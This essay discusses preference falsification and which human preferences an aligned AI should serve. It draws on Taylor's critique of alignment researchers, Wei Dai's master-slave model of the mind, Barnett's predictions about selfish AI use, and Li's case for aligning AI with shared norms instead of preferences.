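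Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) found that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. Students, for example, expected a cash payment to increase their peers' willingness to give blood more than it did. This doesn't by itself show that anyone was hiding a kind impulse, but it does explain why they might want to, since people who believe everyone else is motivated by money may be embarrassed that they aren't.

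John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner (2002) came closer to observing this directly. They found that people gave more to a charity when they got a small product in return, and that the product increased giving more when the need was serious. Simply wanting the product wouldn't explain that difference. The researchers concluded that the exchange gave people a self-interested excuse for acting on compassion. Still, a small purchase is weak evidence of how willing people are to make large sacrifices for others.

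These findings fit poorly with Taylor's view that purely altruistic preferences usually come from subtracting selfish ones. She may be right about people who make a show of selflessness. But an AI that discounted every generous statement would misread a man who says he volunteers "for the networking" when he actually likes helping, and he would find the mistake hard to correct.

### When people instruct or train a machine

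Delegating a task to a machine gives people a new way to avoid spelling out what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. Some participants delegated the reporting to a machine. They asked for more cheating when they could instruct it loosely, by choosing training examples or setting a general goal, than when they had to write out exactly what it should report.

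Setting "profit" as the goal resembles choosing not to look at the partner's payment, since the person never has to write "report a six when you roll a two". But the vagueness that makes cheating comfortable also makes it hard to tell from the instruction alone who wanted the machine to lie. Some of these people probably did, and others may not have thought through what it would do.

People also change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Participants rejected more unfair offers if they believed their answers would train an AI to make proposals, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training themselves.

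Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 to teach an AI to treat people fairly still wants the $2. Both this want and the law-level preference for a fair AI are real, but a system that learned only from the rejection would misjudge how much this person wants money. When Treiman, Ho and Kool invited people back and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time, those who had previously trained one kept turning down unfair offers. They may have come to care more about fairness, or they may just have formed a habit.

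## Who can build an aligned AI, and which preferences it should serve

If an AI is to learn from people's choices, somebody has to decide how it should interpret them. Taylor doubts that people who have lost track of their own wants can do this. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. "Friendly AI" means something only if it connects to something a person actually wants.
2. Research this hard has to be planned from the researcher's own values.
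3. People who deeply falsify their preferences can't plan from their own values.
4. So at least one person who doesn't falsify in this way must take part, above all in deciding how to define human values.

Taylor also describes how researchers lose touch with what they want. They start with ordinary wants, and the people around them emphasise the long-term ones that serve the common good. This leads them to AI and then to alignment, which they barely understand, so they copy other people's idea of good research. Eventually they notice they aren't motivated to "optimise the human utility function". Taylor finds this absurd, because their utility function is supposed to be whatever motivates them. Her summary, which she says is imprecise, is that "If you don't want it, it's not a friendly AI".

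### The committee's utility function

Taylor imagines an institution that makes everyone in it optimise a utility function U designed by a committee. Unless the committee has a reliable way to work out human values, U will differ from them, and everyone will be working towards the wrong goal. Taylor says such an institution has the same problem as a paperclip maximiser.

Suppose the committee scores futures by income and length of life, and forgets friendship. An AI that maximised this score might give everyone a long, wealthy and solitary life. Any employee who imagined living that way would see the mistake, but their job is to serve U rather than consult their own reactions.

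The committee can't fix this by setting U to "make friendly AI", because somebody still has to give that phrase meaning by wanting something. Taylor compares the phrase to a token in the programming language LISP. A programmer can name a variable HAPPINESS without giving the computer any information about happiness.

Taylor allows that an organisation might work if only some of its members deeply falsified their preferences, provided everyone could tell which ones they were. Otherwise, people might mistake the falsifiers' obedience for evidence of what humans want. This condition is very hard to meet, because a lab that preferred applicants who were in touch with their wants would give everyone else a reason to fake it. One commenter raised a related danger, that readers would adopt "I want X" as part of an ideology without actually wanting X. Taylor answered that people had already done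 this with friendly AI and that she was trying to correct it, but her answer doesn't help a lab tell who is falsifying their preferences.

The example shows that hard work doesn't make up for a bad target, but not that the staff must work from their own values, since the committee could also discover its mistake by asking people outside the building.

### Pay, curiosity and duty

An optician with perfect eyesight can make good glasses for someone else by asking which lens looks clearer. Even if he does it purely for the money, the glasses serve something the customer wants.

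Pay works here because the customer will soon notice if the glasses are wrong. It works less well when the employer can't check the result, because pay then rewards whatever looks like progress. A lab has no quick test for whether it has defined human values correctly. Taylor says that in her own research she was pretending to try to solve the problem, and that pretending might have worked for a much easier problem.

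Curiosity is a person's own desire, so it seems to meet Taylor's requirement. A commenter on Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) described babies who push a foot pedal to move a mobile above their crib until they can predict what it will do, and then lose interest. Curiosity can drive learning without pay or praise, but it ends when the puzzle is solved, which may be long before the result is useful to anyone. Taylor also enjoyed her research at first, but that evidently didn't protect her from the confusion she later described.

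A sense of duty only sometimes leads people to do the work. Alexander mentioned Michael Vassar's complaint that many people volunteered to help the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), but few followed through once he gave them projects. That fits Taylor's picture of people who mainly want to look helpful, though some of the projects may have been dull. Another commenter said he deliberately told people about his work, because he'd look bad if they asked later and he had done nothing. So people who want to impress others can still get work done, as long as those others ask for results.

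Taylor's second premise is therefore too strong as a claim about research in general, but it is much more plausible for the task of defining human values. If a customer says a lens looks clearer just to please the optician, the glasses will be wrong. An optician who has always tried to please people might not suspect this, or he might be unusually good at spotting it. Taylor drew her argument from her own experience of preference falsification, although she says she could begin to approach the real problem only after leaving the field.

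She also makes a moral version of the argument. Competent adults are both moral agents, responsible for what they do, and moral patients, whose interests count. If researchers don't treat themselves as moral patients, Taylor sees little reason to expect them to treat the rest of humanity that way. She compares them to colonisers who say they are acting for the colonised, and nobody can judge that claim fairly while the colonised can't speak. I think the comparison proves less than she wants, since an exhausted parent can neglect her own sleep and still know what her baby needs.

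### Partial falsification, time and MIRI

One commenter asked whether someone who falsified only some preferences, under outside pressure, would still be unable to build a friendly AI. Such a person could start from a still-coherent goal and build up an understanding from there. Taylor didn't settle this in her reply. She distinguished falsification between people from falsification inside one mind, and suggested starting with falsification between people, because two people can observe the same society but not each other's thoughts.

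The objection is a good one, because a researcher who hides her wish for status may still sincerely want her children to live, and she can make plans based on that. If so, Taylor's conclusion applies only to people with almost no sincere wants, and Taylor gives no way to tell how many are enough.

The same commenter asked how people could reconcile short-term and long-term wants without falsifying either. Taylor pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and a prediction of future reward can act as a reward now. Suppose a house is worth 100 to a buyer, and a successful negotiation raises the chance of getting it from 30% to 90%. The expected value rises by 60, and the buyer is happy before moving in. Taylor thought this needn't involve falsification if people know which benefits are short-term and don't let the long-term benefits completely overwrite the short-term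 ones.

Another commenter asked whether Taylor was saying that MIRI enforced altruism in its employees, and if so, how. She referred to an earlier discussion of standard security practices, in which someone had pointed out that such practices generally exist to make people act against their interests. Some participants thought researchers could build friendly AI under those conditions anyway. The discussion is evidence of what those participants believed, but not of what MIRI enforced. Security rules also don't necessarily cause preference falsification. For example, counting the till every evening stops a bank cashier from stealing, but she still knows she'd like the money.

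Taylor isn't very worried that researchers who know what they want would build an AI only for themselves. She thinks most of the difficulty lies in aligning an AI with even one person, and that well-designed incentives could protect everyone else. But one person may have more than one set of preferences.

### Dai's divided mind

Wei Dai posted *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* in December 2009 as a test for anyone who proposes to extract people's preferences into a well-defined form. He describes a simple agent with two parts, a "master" that stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind and a "slave" that stands for the conscious parts. The master wants health, sex, status and power. The slave wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

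The master can't act or speak. It controls the slave by causing pleasure and pain, and by changing which things the slave values for their own sake. For instance, it might make the slave obsessed with number theory to gain status as a mathematician. Later the slave may suddenly feel that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, without knowing that the master has found a better route to status and power.

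This agent can honestly say that it loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part that speaks doesn't know about the master. It can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and lose its altruism once it has power. Dai was thinking of Bertrand Russell when he wrote about people who leave their old interests for political causes. He later added that he had come to feel much more empathy for such people.

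Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should extract:

- **Both parts as one agent.** The master's goals then look like the real ones, and the slave looks like a subroutine that carries them out.
- **The conscious part alone.** Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and this part also runs daily life. But its values keep changing, so the result depends on when the extraction happens.
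- **A compromise between the two.** Dai thought this was closest to Robin Hanson's view, but said he didn't really understand the rationale.

Suppose a lawyer wants above all to build up her firm at 30, but cares mostly about clean water at 45. Unconsciously, she wants status throughout. An AI can enlarge her firm, build wells or make her a celebrity. The scores below are invented, and the compromise is a plain average of the conscious and unconscious scores.

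| Plan | Conscious, age 30 | Conscious, age 45 | Unconscious | Compromise, age 30 | Compromise, age 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the firm | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Build wells | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Make her a celebrity | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

An AI that serves her conscious values will enlarge the firm if it extracts them when she is 30, and build wells if it extracts them when she is 45. The result of the even compromise also depends on her age at extraction. Serving the unconscious part gives a stable answer, but she would reject it at either age. The AI could keep updating as she changes, but then her unconscious part would be steering it through her conscious values.

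### Replies to Dai

One commenter on Dai's post saw nothing wrong with the randomness, arguing that people want what they want even if chance played a part, and that this is particularly clear in romantic relationships. That's a fair answer for a lawyer who lives with her changing values, but it is less reassuring if a powerful AI acts permanently on the values she happened to hold on one day.

Another commenter imagined extracting values from a boy who likes sweets and Xbox games and thinks girls are icky. An AI that protected his conscious values from change would keep him that way forever. Someone replied that he was glad to have changed, but that for the person he had been fifteen years earlier the changes were "a disaster, tantamount to death". So it matters when a person's values are extracted, even if nearly everyone would regard the later changes as growing up.

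A commenter also supported compromise, suggesting that the conscious part would benefit from holding values closer to the master's because the master would then need to change them less often. The drawback is that a gap between the two sets of values often helps convince other people to associate with you. Dai asked what the conscious part would owe the master if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI. The commenter found this hard to imagine without a complete redesign of the human mind, since neither part can function without the other.

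Others rejected the division itself. One argued that the conscious part is mostly a spokesperson that takes credit for what the rest of the brain does. In the discussion of Alexander's essay, which expanded Dai's model, a commenter said she had never felt divided, and that inner conflict showed only that she was sometimes conflicted. Another accepted separating conscious from unconscious processes, but doubted that the unconscious ones form a coherent, scheming agent. That doubt matters because the master's stable goals make it a candidate for extraction. Dai had assumed that stability, and acknowledged that real humans are much more complicated. He has since said that the model may be too bleak, and that altruism may be a real part of people that becomes active mainly when others are watching.

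His later post *Where do selfish values come from?* raises a similar problem about timing. In one of its designs, a selfish agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. If it wakes in a red room, it stops caring about anyone who woke in a green one. Dai points out that a human might see such a change as a mistake and try to undo it. But someone who undid every such change would no longer be selfish.

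Taylor's question of who can do the research is separate from Dai's question of whose preferences should count, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Dai's number theorist could become an alignment researcher and wholeheartedly want a friendly AI because his unconscious part sees status in it. He would seem to pass Taylor's test, but he would lose interest once the status was to be had in other work. Even a researcher whose motives never changed would have to decide whether the AI should serve the lawyer's preferences at 30 or at 45.

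### Selfish customers and philosophical mistakes

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, predicts that people will use aligned AIs mostly to increase their own consumption. He cites 2019 data showing that the median American household devoted only 3.1% of its spending to voluntary gifts and charity. Aligned AI would in effect make people much richer, and he expects them to spend the extra wealth much as they spend money now. Companies could try to sell AIs that work for all humanity, but customers generally want AIs that work for them in particular.

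If Barnett is right, people's selfish wants will probably be met. A company can learn that people want bigger houses even if none of its employees are in touch with their own desires. This weakens Taylor's case but doesn't defeat it, because some people buy bigger houses to impress their parents rather than for themselves.

One commenter told Barnett that selfishness worried them less than moral, philosophical and strategic errors. They suspected that people's selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was vastly richer. If someone wants to spend only $1 million a year on themselves and earns $100 million, 99% is left for other purposes, and their moral views will determine where it goes. Barnett answered that people today are much richer than their ancestors but not obviously more generous. That's reasonable evidence about the effect of past increases in wealth, but it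 can't show what would happen after an increase many times larger.

Wei Dai shares the commenter's worry about error. In recent comments, Dai calls morality "in large part a status game", and says people rarely discuss this because talking about status hurts their own. He also thinks most people lack the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. AI may not help enough, because training needs a lot of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the same danger that AI's wisdom will lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. Similarly, pay and praise motivate human researchers best where someone can check the answer.

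### The case against preferences

Taylor and Dai both assume that an AI should serve preferences, once someone has found the right ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges this assumption, which it says dominates alignment theory and practice, often under the names "reward" and "utility". Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that the alternative is to treat AI systems more like tools built for particular purposes, and to align each with norms that the people affected could agree on.

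In Li's hospital example, nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, so an AI trained on their pooled preferences could misrepresent both. But the two professions share principles that an AI could follow, such as respect for patients' autonomy. It could ask for a patient's consent without knowing whether the conscious or unconscious part of her was answering.

This avoids some of Dai's problem but brings back some of Taylor's. Shared norms are collective codes, which on her account leave out most of what individuals want. People also have to negotiate the norms, and Kuran's work suggests they may hide their views while doing so. Li adds that the burden of taking part may fall unevenly, so groups with fewer resources could end up with worse alignment.

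Another response is to keep asking what individuals prefer, but also to ask why. Li describes a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues to replace "thin" values, which come with little or no justification, with "thick" ones that include reasons for accepting them. They argue that thin values can easily come from manipulation, addiction or an imbalance of power. If the AI asked the diner why she said "Thai", she might admit that it was because her boss loves Thai food. But Dai's number theorist would sincerely answer that he loves numbers.
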